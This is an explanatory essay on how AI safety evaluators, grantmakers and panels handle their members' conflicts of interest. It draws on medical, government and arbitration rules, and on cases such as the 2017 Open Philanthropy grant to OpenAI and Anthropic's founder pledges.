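# Managing conflicts of interest in a small, socially dense AI safety community

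## What a conflict of interest is and why AI oversight has so many

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could improperly influence a person's official judgement, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company on trial has one, as does a doctor who advises a regulator on a drug while earning consulting fees from its manufacturer. Such conflicts are unusually common in the oversight of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because many people who understand the most capable AI systems have worked for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies, or depend on grants from a few large donors. An oversight body is any panel, funder, evaluator or public office that other people rely on to judge AI companies or AI risk, and each must decide how to handle its members' ties to these companies and donors.

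### Primary duty and secondary interest

Much of the current thinking comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) distinguished a professional's primary interest, the purpose of the job, from secondary interests that might conflict with it. The US Institute of Medicine built on his work in a 2009 report on doctors' and researchers' ties to industry. Its chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the patient's welfare for a doctor, and an accurate finding about what the model can do for someone who tests an AI model.

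Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition, and favours to friends, family or students. Most are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Policies concentrate on money. According to the National Academies, this is because officials can count it, compare it and regulate it more fairly, not because it corrupts more than friendship or ambition does. That is sensible, but focusing on money leaves a gap in a community where colleagues also marry, share houses and fund one another's projects.

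People often take offence when told they have a conflict of interest, and some institutions have switched to softer phrases such as "relationships with industry". The National Academies reject the euphemism because finding a conflict is a judgement "about the situation and not about the professional". A policy that tried to judge the professional would have to establish motives, which outsiders can rarely do, especially for the hundreds of small choices in a piece of research. People can also be influenced without noticing it, and a serious inquiry into motives would be slow and intrusive.

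People often cannot judge a researcher's work on its merits and ignore the shareholding, because most of those who depend on an expert decision cannot check it, and those who can may not finish until after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on each side, so whether people accept them depends on whether they trust the person who made them. A verdict that a new AI model is safe to release can easily be such a decision.

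Some problems resemble conflicts of interest but need different treatment. In a conflict of obligation, two real duties clash, as when an evaluator has promised a company confidentiality and then discovers a danger that the public ought to hear about. In a conflict of commitment, one activity takes time from another, as when a professor's panel work crowds out teaching. A person can also be biased, in the sense of holding a strong view without standing to gain from it.

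Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies assess severity by asking how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the amount of discretion the person has. Harm depends on the importance of the primary interest, the number of people the decision affects, and how accountable the decision-maker is to others. By these criteria, a panel member with a large holding in a private AI company has a severe conflict if the panel's verdict could change the company's value. A single speaking fee from some years ago is a much less severe conflict, and even less so if the person only runs a fixed set of tests that someone else chose. Independent review can make a conflict less dangerous, provided the reviewers have no conflicts of their own, which is hard to ensure in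 a small field.

### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

Policies commonly distinguish three types of conflict of interest. The OECD's *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service*, written for its member governments, give workable definitions. An actual conflict exists when someone has both a duty and a private interest that could influence how they perform it. For example, a member of a scientific panel owns shares in an AI company while helping to write the panel's chapter on that company's safety record. The conflict is actual even if the shares have no effect on the chapter. If they did affect it, the OECD would call that misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption.

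A potential conflict would become actual if the person took on a particular duty. Suppose a grantmaker who handles only university scholarships is married to an engineer at an AI company, and the grantmaker's employer treats a spouse's interest as the employee's own (an imputed interest). The conflict becomes actual when the grantmaker is assigned to review a proposal to audit that company.

A person appears to have a conflict of interest when their circumstances would lead a reasonable outsider to doubt their impartiality, even if nobody has broken a rule on financial interests. For example, an evaluator who owns no shares in any AI company might be testing a model whose lead developer is a close friend and former housemate.

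The National Academies object to this last category. They argue that all conflicts are a matter of appearances, because the rules exist for people who cannot know what the decision-maker is thinking. In their view, distinguishing "perceived" from "actual" conflicts implies that a conflict is real only once someone has given in to it, and lets ignorant or hostile observers attack proper conduct as suspicious. This is a good objection to loose wording, but a policy can meet it by specifying the observer. The OECD asks managers to consider what a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would think. That standard excludes gossip but still covers the evaluator and the former housemate.

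### The remedies

The usual first step is a declaration of interests, a form on which a person lists relevant ties for the body that appoints them. Disclosure means telling others, such as the public or fellow members, about a tie. Neither step removes the conflict, and the OECD asks organisations to say so in their policies, because people easily mistake a completed form for a solution.

The stronger remedies change what the person does or owns. Recusal means staying out of a discussion or decision because of a conflict, by choice or by order. Divestment means selling or giving up the holding that causes the conflict. A waiver is formal permission, with reasons given, to take part despite a financial conflict. A cooling-off period is a set time that must pass after a tie ends before the person can take part in a related decision, for instance between leaving an AI company and evaluating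 its models.

For US federal employees, the Office of Government Ethics' *Resolving Conflicts of Interest* gives a rough order of preference among remedies. Recusal is often enough, but not when nobody else can readily do the work or when the matter is central to the job. The agency may then direct the employee to sell the asset creating the conflict. Agencies generally consider an individual waiver only when neither recusal nor a sale is reasonable. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a study of the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that a waiver acknowledges that a conflict exists. The waiver removes the criminal liability that federal law would otherwise attach to taking part.

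### The bodies that oversee AI

On scientific panels, researchers assess the evidence on AI for governments and the public. The United Nations has one, and its members' ties are already in dispute. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on the panel's links to donors who had financed leading AI companies.

Grantmakers decide which people and projects receive philanthropic money, so their judgement about AI risk determines which research groups, watchdogs and training schemes exist. This makes them overseers too, though perhaps less obviously than a panel. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes staff who seek out founders, propose new organisations to them and help fill the organisations' boards. People can lose their jobs when a grantmaker decides not to renew a grant.

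Evaluators are organisations outside an AI company that test its models or check its safety claims. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking all leading AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. The letter also set minimum standards for independence. No AI company should own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. These conditions deal mainly with institutional conflicts, which arise from an organisation's funding, ownership or need for access. An evaluator could meet all of them and still have a tester whose shares or marriage creates a conflict, which is presumably why the Forum separately asks evaluators to disclose and mitigate potential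 conflicts.

Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models and advise ministers or agencies. Their staff are public employees, and ordinary government ethics rules usually apply to them.

### A small pool of people

All of these bodies recruit from a small field. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A broader count, which includes nonprofits, university groups and government institutes, comes to about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, some 600 of them in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. That figure leaves out people who do similar work under another name. But it also overstates the supply available to an oversight body, which usually wants senior people, who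 are scarcer than newcomers.

They come from the same employers partly because those companies have the most capable models and the staff who have worked on them longest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws together research showing that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form. Researchers who probe the models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. People who want deep experience with these systems therefore have a strong reason to work at one of these companies, where jobs often come with shares.

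Funding is also concentrated. Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of eleven funders from the summer of 2026, Coefficient gave more than twice as much in 2025 as the other ten combined, though many of the digest's figures are best guesses. The eleven funders together employ only about 110 people on AI safety, 70 of them at Coefficient. One of the newer funders, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI.

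Grants also shape the public sector's workforce. When governments set up their AI institutes, they needed hundreds of people with technical governance experience who would turn down corporate salaries. According to an 80,000 Hours guide, many came from nonprofits and had gained that experience through grant-supported fellowships and research programmes. The guide itself illustrates the problem, since it opens by disclosing that Coefficient is the charity's main funder and the author's former employer. This isn't improper, and the author was right to disclose it, but it may be hard to find an account of the field's funding by someone who has inside knowledge and no connection to the largest funder.

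Evaluators have drawn the sharpest criticism for conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points to the same people appearing on the boards and staff lists of supposedly separate organisations.

### Expertise against independence

Excluding everyone with a tie might deprive an oversight body of the people who understand the subject, but without any exclusions the body might not be believed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, says that many experts hold equity in these companies, that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors, and that including them without safeguards creates obvious conflicts. It borrows public registers of interests and cooling-off periods from established auditing, but because the pool of experts is small, it allows auditors to depart from such practices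 if they justify the departures and disclose them prominently.

The same argument has reached Washington. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing evaluators as too close to the top companies. AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that company employees are well suited to judge what the models can do. The companies have an obvious stake in that answer, but it may still be right. That depends largely on how many qualified people have no relevant tie, and on how much experts with ties know that others could not learn in reasonable time. Both will vary with the task. A panel that summarises published research can recruit from a much wider pool than an evaluator that needs someone to analyse a company's unreleased model in detail.

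Medicine faced the same problem decades earlier. When the National Academies examined the FDA's committees in the early 1990s, drug and device makers had turned to the same academics whose advice the agency wanted. The rules treated so many relationships as disqualifying that they affected nearly every committee member, and the agency had to consider waivers at almost every meeting. The investigators found no evidence that many members were deciding matters in which they had significant personal financial interests. But they worried that the constant waivers made the system look compromised, and that the procedure put the agency's access to experts at risk while doing little to protect its decisions. The OECD notes that strict rules can also deter people from serving in public office at all.

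The FDA's difficulty shows why a conflict-of-interest policy needs to be measured by its effects on both decisions and public trust. These measures match the two purposes that the National Academies assign to such policies, protecting the integrity of professional judgement and sustaining public confidence in it. The effect on decisions is how ties, or rules about ties, change what a body concludes, such as how its members vote or which projects it funds. The effect on public trust is how they change outsiders' confidence in those conclusions. A rule can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Removing a respected specialist may reassure the public but make the panel more likely to err, while a panel full of shareholders may reach the right answer without convincing the public.

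## Recording the ties: funding, employment, family and housing

People can't judge how a tie affects decisions or public trust until someone records it. The best documented case in AI safety began in March 2017, when the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The people named on the grant's public page later held senior posts at Anthropic, in philanthropy and in the US government.

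### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The grant was for $30 million, paid at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected its partnership with OpenAI to bring more benefit than the money alone. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, also records the same sum and board seat.

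In two sentences near the bottom of the page, under the heading "Relationship disclosures", Open Philanthropy said that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

This disclosure was unusually frank, but the page does not make clear how the ties affected the decision. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this larger grant. Its staff then visited OpenAI and consulted their technical advisers and other organisations. They had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the two best candidates for such a partnership, largely on the advisers' views, and at least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. The page does not indicate whether those two gave an opinion on OpenAI, or whether they or Karnofsky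 recused themselves from any part of the decision. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the page before publication.

Open Philanthropy counted the social ties in the grant's favour. It expected the existing informal relationships between the two staffs, and their shared location in San Francisco, to help them communicate. That was a sensible consideration, but the same relationships made the case for the grant harder for an outsider to trust.

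The grant drew criticism within weeks. The 2017 blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* calculated that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The post argued that, besides money, OpenAI was gaining the public backing of a funder associated with safety. Open Philanthropy had explained the size by saying that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI had enough other income not to depend on the grant. A funder with no personal ties to OpenAI could have found those reasons persuasive. It would have been much easier to believe that Open Philanthropy had decided on the same grounds if it had added a sentence saying who had advised on the grant and who had stayed out of the decision.

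### Where the same people went next

A record made in 2017 would soon have been out of date. After Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, Daniela Amodei took a job at OpenAI and rose to vice-president. In 2021 she, her brother Dario and five others who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board the same year. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president and chairs the board.

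Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, remained at Open Philanthropy. In 2023 he took a leave of absence to work directly on AI safety, starting with safety standards for AI companies. In 2024 he moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He said that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, which Fortune (2025) reported the following month. He later led a revision of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of more powerful models.

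Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. He also served as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can now elect a majority of the company's directors. He left the trust in April 2024, the same month the US Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He therefore joined the government with ties to two leading developers and to a group that became an evaluator of both. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", so a form that covered only shareholdings could have missed his tie to the company.

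Others have moved from the funder to the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving after more than six years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Moves in either direction matter to an oversight body, because a former grantmaker may still have friends who decide which of the company's critics get funded, and a former company employee may still own its shares.

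### Karnofsky's disclosures about his wife's shares

In 2023 Karnofsky disclosed that his wife owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. She had made a pledge, not legally binding, to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares, but had not pledged any of her OpenAI shares. He said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict if he wasn't sure the other person knew about it.

When Karnofsky moved to Carnegie, a reader asked whether he was doing anything to reduce his conflict of interest, since he might be among the people with the most to lose from a pause in AI development. He answered that his wife did not plan to divest in full. He wrote that the decision was hers, and that selling or donating all her shares could affect how Anthropic was governed, because they carried important voting rights. He also thought a sale would do little about the conflict, because he could not claim to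 be impartial while married to the company's president. He added that his new job gave him no authority over grants, and that the policies he supported would, if anything, mostly reduce the value of the shares.

His point about impartiality is the most persuasive, and it applies well beyond his own case. If someone's spouse runs a company, selling the shares removes that financial interest, but the person is still loyal to their spouse and still has a stake in the spouse's salary and reputation. Limiting the person's formal powers does more to protect impartiality than selling the shares.

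The argument about voting rights was reasonable in 2024 but may be weaker now. Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic planned to issue one special share to a company owned jointly by its seven founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no right to profits, so the founders' majority no longer depends on each founder's ordinary shares. A new declaration would need to establish whether a founder could sell their ordinary shares and keep a say in the founders' company.

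### What to write down

The 2017 disclosures are a good model for which kinds of ties to record, but each entry needs more detail before anyone can judge how serious the conflict is.

| Tie made public in 2017 | What a full record would add |
|---|---|
| $30 million grant to OpenAI | OpenAI's total income, to show how much the grant mattered to it |
| Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board | The date he left, and his part in later grants that affected OpenAI or its competitors |
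| Two advisers employed by OpenAI | Whether they advised on this grant, and any pay or shares they received |
| A shared house | When each person moved in and out |
| Karnofsky's engagement to Daniela Amodei | The date of the marriage, and her later jobs and shareholdings |

Every entry also needs a source, the date someone last checked it, and a note of what the person did about the tie. The oversight body does not have to publish all of this. It may need to know who lives with whom in order to assign work, while the public may need to know only that a member stayed out of a decision because of a personal relationship.

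According to a reader who questioned Karnofsky in 2023, Open Philanthropy decided during 2017 to stop publishing relationship disclosures in most cases. If so, this grant is well documented partly because of when it was made, and there may be no public record of similar ties in later grants.

### Coefficient Giving's share of the funding

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the organization wanted to distinguish itself from Good Ventures and attract other donors. Moskovitz was still its biggest funder. A month before the change, it had acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and had urged others to correct its blind spots.

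That share is less certain than many summaries suggest. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an online article from 2026, puts it at 30 to 40% of all tracked funding and gives a total of $336 million for AI safety since 2017, but later gives the same figure as the total for every cause since 2011. Neither total can be right if 80,000 Hours is correct that Coefficient gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 alone. Transformer's comparison of the founders' pledges with Coefficient's lifetime giving implies a total of around $4 billion across all causes.

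The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* is a better starting point. Its estimates imply that Coefficient supplied over two-thirds of the eleven funders' giving in 2025. That total excludes government funding and the AI companies' own spending on safety. Someone recording Coefficient's share should therefore write "over two-thirds of giving by eleven philanthropic funders in 2025, estimated" rather than "two-thirds of AI safety funding".

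### Money from Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's rise could reduce this dependence on one donor, but the new money would come from people whose wealth depends on a company under evaluation. Dario Amodei announced in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all seven founders would give away 80% of their wealth. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* dates the essay to 26 January 2026.

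Published values for the pledge have risen quickly. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which would make the seven pledges worth about $21 billion. Transformer calculated $37.8 billion in March. By November, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put the commitment at $112 billion, based on the IPO price. All of these figures can be correct for their dates, because Anthropic's valuation kept rising.

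*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separates the founders' pledge from the other sources of Anthropic money. The table restates the estimates at $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic went public.

| Source of money | Approximate value at $83 a share | Terms and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Revocable and not legally binding; sales restricted for up to a year |
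| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Shares already transferred; no timetable for giving |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | About half of staff take part; most holders face restrictions of up to 180 days |
| Company match for staff pledges | $46 billion | Three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, one for one for newer staff |

Little of this had reached charities by the end of 2026. Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February, so some already had cash to give. But Pollard reports that many staff cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of the money may go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. Even so, 1% of the founders' pledges would roughly match what Coefficient planned to spend on AI safety in 2026.

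The type of donor affects how to classify a gift. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the Public Benefit Fund as a company that Anthropic wholly owns. A grant from the fund to an evaluator would therefore be money from Anthropic, even if the fund were listed as the donor. A gift from an Anthropic employee is private money, though the employee may still hold shares in the company.

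A donor may keep influence over shares after giving them away. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Anthropic's filings that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. A record should therefore list who owns the shares, who votes them and who gains if they rise in value.

### Direct and two-step ties

A direct tie connects an overseer to the company it judges, for example when a panel member owns shares in the company or an evaluator receives money from it. A two-step tie runs through someone else, most often a donor who holds shares in the company and also funds the evaluator. Forms with only the question "Do you receive money from an AI company?" identify direct ties but miss two-step ones.

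*Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives an example involving SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on their safety practices. The chain runs as follows:

Anthropic → Jaan Tallinn, an early investor → SaferAI, which Tallinn funds → SaferAI's rating of Anthropic

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and, according to the article, is SaferAI's main funder. The worry is that SaferAI's staff might soften a rating of Anthropic without being asked, because they know a harsh one could reduce the value of his investment. The tie is much weaker if the rating has little effect on Anthropic's value, if Tallinn no longer has a large stake in the company, or if SaferAI could easily replace his funding.

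The article also reports that SaferAI has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, although Anthropic still ranks first. The cuts are some evidence that SaferAI isn't simply protecting its funder's investment, but they don't settle the matter, since nobody knows what scores an evaluator with different funding would have given. Because the article makes mistakes about Coefficient, an oversight body should confirm the funding with SaferAI before recording it. The article also says that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its rating methods. This direct tie may deserve more attention than the donor, because the researcher is more closely involved in the ratings.

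A similar chain links Moskovitz to Transformer, a publication that reports on Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a non-voting observer on its board, and that his investment was expected to be worth billions. Moskovitz funds Coefficient, which is Transformer's main funder. Transformer disclosed the Coefficient grant in its own article on Anthropic's donors. Coefficient's role might protect Transformer's independence if Coefficient's staff choose grants without regard to the investment, so a record should name the grantmaker and the people there who make the decisions.

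Two-step ties can also bias an evaluator against a company. An evaluator whose donor owns shares in one AI company might be too harsh on that company's competitors. The record therefore needs to cover the donor's holdings across the industry, not just in the company under review.

If an oversight body followed every such chain, it would record a tie to Coefficient for almost everyone in AI safety, and the record would no longer help it distinguish between people. A workable rule might be to trace only donors who supply a substantial part of an organisation's income, say 10% or more, and to ask them about their holdings in the companies the organisation evaluates. The body could lower the threshold for donors who also have a personal relationship with the organisation's staff.

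### Is the circle closed?

Critics argue that the people who build AI systems, fund the watchdogs and judge the results form a closed circle with shared friends, offices and beliefs. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, in response to Dario Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators such as METR inside AI companies. Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre shared with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

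Funding could favour AI companies' interests without anyone giving an improper order, because donors who work at those companies may prefer projects that help them manage risk over campaigns to stop them. Transformer expects organisations such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, to receive little of the Anthropic money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. But a grantmaker might also turn PauseAI down because it disagrees with the group's strategy, which would be bias and not a conflict of interest. Telling the two apart would require comparing Coefficient's decisions with those of funders who hold similar views but have no stake in Anthropic, and the field has few such funders.

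Transformer reports that Anthropic's revised policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

In their defence, the people involved disclosed these ties themselves. Open Philanthropy reported the shared house, Karnofsky described his wife's shares, and METR wrote about its social connections. Disclosure deserves credit, but it does not remove the conflicts. It also distorts comparisons, because critics have much less to quote from an organisation that discloses nothing.

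A second reply is that there was hardly anyone else to ask for money. The 80,000 Hours figure of $9 million for 2017 presumably excludes the OpenAI grant, since one year's instalment was $10 million. In a field that small, an organisation that refused the largest funder might not have existed. This explains well how the ties arose, but it is a weaker defence of keeping them now that more donors are available, particularly if the newer ones hold shares in the same few companies.

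People inside the circle don't always agree either. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Moskovitz stands to gain billions from Anthropic's success, but he has publicly worried that the company and the rest of the industry are moving too fast for society to control. Shared money and history don't guarantee approval, but they might still affect which criticisms people make in public and how hard they press them.

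The evaluator METR told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has declined other donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from those companies' employees. METR's refusals remove some of the most obvious financial ties, but its staff still have friends at the companies they evaluate.

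## Deciding which personal ties count: spouses, partners, housemates and friends

An evaluator that refuses AI companies' money still has to decide whether an employee may test a model built by a friend, a housemate or a former partner. The older rules in government and commercial arbitration agree that a spouse counts, but they differ considerably on everyone else and do not seem designed for group houses.

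### Spouses and households in US federal law

US federal employees face two rules, and the much stricter one is a criminal statute, section 208 of Title 18. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994), it bars employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter that will affect their own finances or those of certain people with ties to them. The only personal ties that count are to a spouse or minor child, whose interests the law treats as the employee's own. A government tester whose husband owned shares in an AI company could therefore commit a crime by evaluating that company's model. If the couple had lived together for ten years without marrying, the statute would not cover his shares.

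The Office of Government Ethics' impartiality regulation, *Personal and business relationships* (2025), 5 C.F.R. 2635.502, fills much of that gap. It tells employees to consider whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question their impartiality. They must do so if a matter is likely to affect a household member's finances, or if someone with whom they have a "covered relationship" is a party to the matter or represents one. Covered relationships include household members, relatives to whom the employee is close, and the employer of a spouse, parent or child.

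The Office of Government Ethics' *Employee's Obligation under 5 C.F.R. § 2635.502(a)* (1994) explains that only a household member's financial interest triggers the test by itself. A live-in partner's shares in an AI company would therefore count, but a sister's would not if she lived elsewhere, however close she was to the employee, unless she was a party to the matter or represented the company. This seems too narrow for an AI oversight body, since a sister's shares could be worth millions.

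The regulation also doesn't define "household". Two people who share a flat and split the bills might be one household or two, so a cautious employee would ask an ethics official. A landlord could count under a different heading, for any financial relationship beyond a "routine consumer transaction". Renting a room from the founder of a company under review would probably qualify, but renting from a large letting firm might not.

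Friends are not on the list of covered relationships, but employees are supposed to apply the same test to any other circumstance that might raise doubts. In one of the regulation's examples, a defence official leads the testing of a jet engine, and the official's lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. The official could reasonably conclude that outsiders would doubt the result. The same reasoning would apply to a tester whose best friend led development of the AI model being tested, and could apply to a former partner.

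The regulation covers only matters that involve specific parties, such as a contract, an investigation or a test of one company's product. It does not apply to an official who helps draft safety legislation for all employers, even if the official's spouse works for one of them. A scientific panel that copied the rule word for word might miss a member whose partner works at an AI company, because the panel's reports cover the whole industry.

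### Why arbitration is a useful comparison

In arbitration, companies or governments take a dispute to private judges whom they help choose. International arbitration is a small profession, and the same lawyer may act as arbitrator in one case and as counsel in the next. The lawyer arguing before an arbitrator may be the arbitrator's colleague on another tribunal, or someone who has appointed them several times before. AI safety has similar overlaps, such as when a researcher reviews a friend's grant application one year and asks that friend for funding the next.

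The profession's best-known rules are the International Bar Association's *IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* (2024), first adopted in 2004. They sort common situations by colour:

- **Red:** a conflict exists. Some are so serious that nobody may consent to them, such as an arbitrator's own significant financial interest in a party. For others, including a close family relationship with a party's director, the arbitrator may serve if everyone involved knows and all the parties expressly agree.
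- **Orange:** the arbitrator must tell the parties, who then have 30 days to object. Close friendship with a party's lawyer or director belongs here, and so does enmity.
- **Green:** the arbitrator need not mention the tie. Examples are belonging to the same professional association as a party's lawyer, speaking at the same conference, or being connected on social media.

"Close family" includes life partners as well as spouses, siblings, parents and children. This suits AI safety better than a rule based on marriage, but it leaves unclear when a new relationship becomes a life partnership.

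The guidelines use separate tests for disclosure and removal. Arbitrators must disclose anything that might raise doubts in the parties' minds, and when unsure, they should disclose. But they should be removed only if a reasonable third person who knew the facts would think improper influence likely. Arbitrators can therefore mention a friendship without conceding that they are unfit to serve. An oversight body in a small field needs a similar separation, because members will hide minor ties if admitting one usually means losing the work.

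The International Bar Association also accepts that repeat appointments may have milder consequences in specialised fields such as maritime and sports arbitration, where parties often draw on the same few people. This allowance covers only repeat appointments, and the lists treat family and friendship as usual. An AI oversight body could reasonably make the same distinction, because a shortage of experts is a good reason to tolerate a history of working together but a much weaker reason to let someone judge their partner's project.

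In arbitration, each side has a lawyer with a strong reason to object to an arbitrator who is friends with the other side. AI oversight mostly lacks this safeguard. When a grantmaker funds a friend, the rejected applicants may never hear about the friendship, and a company has little reason to complain that its evaluator is too friendly. An oversight body therefore can't assume that everyone consents because no one has objected, so it has to assign someone else to object.

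| | 18 U.S.C. 208 | 5 C.F.R. 2635.502 | Arbitration guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarried partner | No | Yes, if in the same household; otherwise under the general test | Yes, if a life partner |
| Former partner | No | Only under the general test | Not named; general test |
| Housemate | No | Yes, if part of the household | Not named; general test |
| Close friend | No | Only under the general test | Yes, orange list |
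| Landlord | No | Probably, if the tenancy is not a routine consumer transaction | Not named; general test |
| How far back | Current interests only | One year for former employers; no period for personal ties | Three years for many professional ties; no period for personal ones |
| Who decides | The statute sets the bar; an agency may grant a waiver | The employee first, then a designated agency official, who may disagree | The arbitrator first, then the parties; an institution or court if someone brings a challenge |

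Former partners are the clearest omission. All three sets of rules were written for workplaces where past relationships between colleagues are presumably rarer than in AI safety, and none sets a time limit after which a past relationship no longer counts.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's draft

AI safety's grantmakers have tried to fill these gaps. The most detailed attempt came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million between 2017 and 2026, many of them to individuals and new projects. In February 2020 one of its managers, Oliver Habryka, posted a draft policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with AI safety's funders and researchers. Habryka explained in *Request for Feedback* (2020) that the fund expected to make many of its grants to people its managers already knew, so the draft required few recusals and tried to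 compensate with a lot of public disclosure.

A manager would have to recuse themselves over a close relative, a current romantic or sexual partner, or a former partner if the relationship had ended less than a year before. After a year, the manager could vote but would have to publicly disclose the past relationship if it was substantial, which the draft suggested might mean more than three dates or longer than two weeks. Ties to housemates and close friends also required public disclosure but not recusal. The draft roughly defined close friends as people who spent four hours a month together, one-to-one or in a small group. Ordinary friendships required neither disclosure nor recusal.

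Several readers thought this too lax. One wanted recusal for any close friendship or active collaboration, and another doubted that people could judge a housemate or a recent partner objectively. Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough to assess a given application, and that they were the most likely to have a conflict. All the managers were part-time and could rarely spend more than an hour together on a grant. If the informed manager withdrew, the others would either reject a good project or take that manager's word for it, in which case their votes would look independent without being so.

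This objection to recusal is serious and applies to any small panel, but it is mostly a reason to find another reviewer. If the only person who can assess an application lives with the applicant, the fund has no independent assessment, whether or not that person votes. Disclosing the relationship would make donors aware of the problem, but the fund would still lack an independent assessment.

EA Funds, which ran the fund, later moved towards the critics' position. An interim internal policy made recusal the default for romantic partners, close friends, close colleagues and housemates. The recused manager would stay out of both the discussion and the vote, though colleagues could still ask for their opinion, as they might ask any referee. If nobody else could evaluate the application, EA Funds would consider sending it to another good funder. It would evaluate the application despite the conflict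 only if sending it elsewhere was difficult and the alternative was no evaluation or a much worse one.

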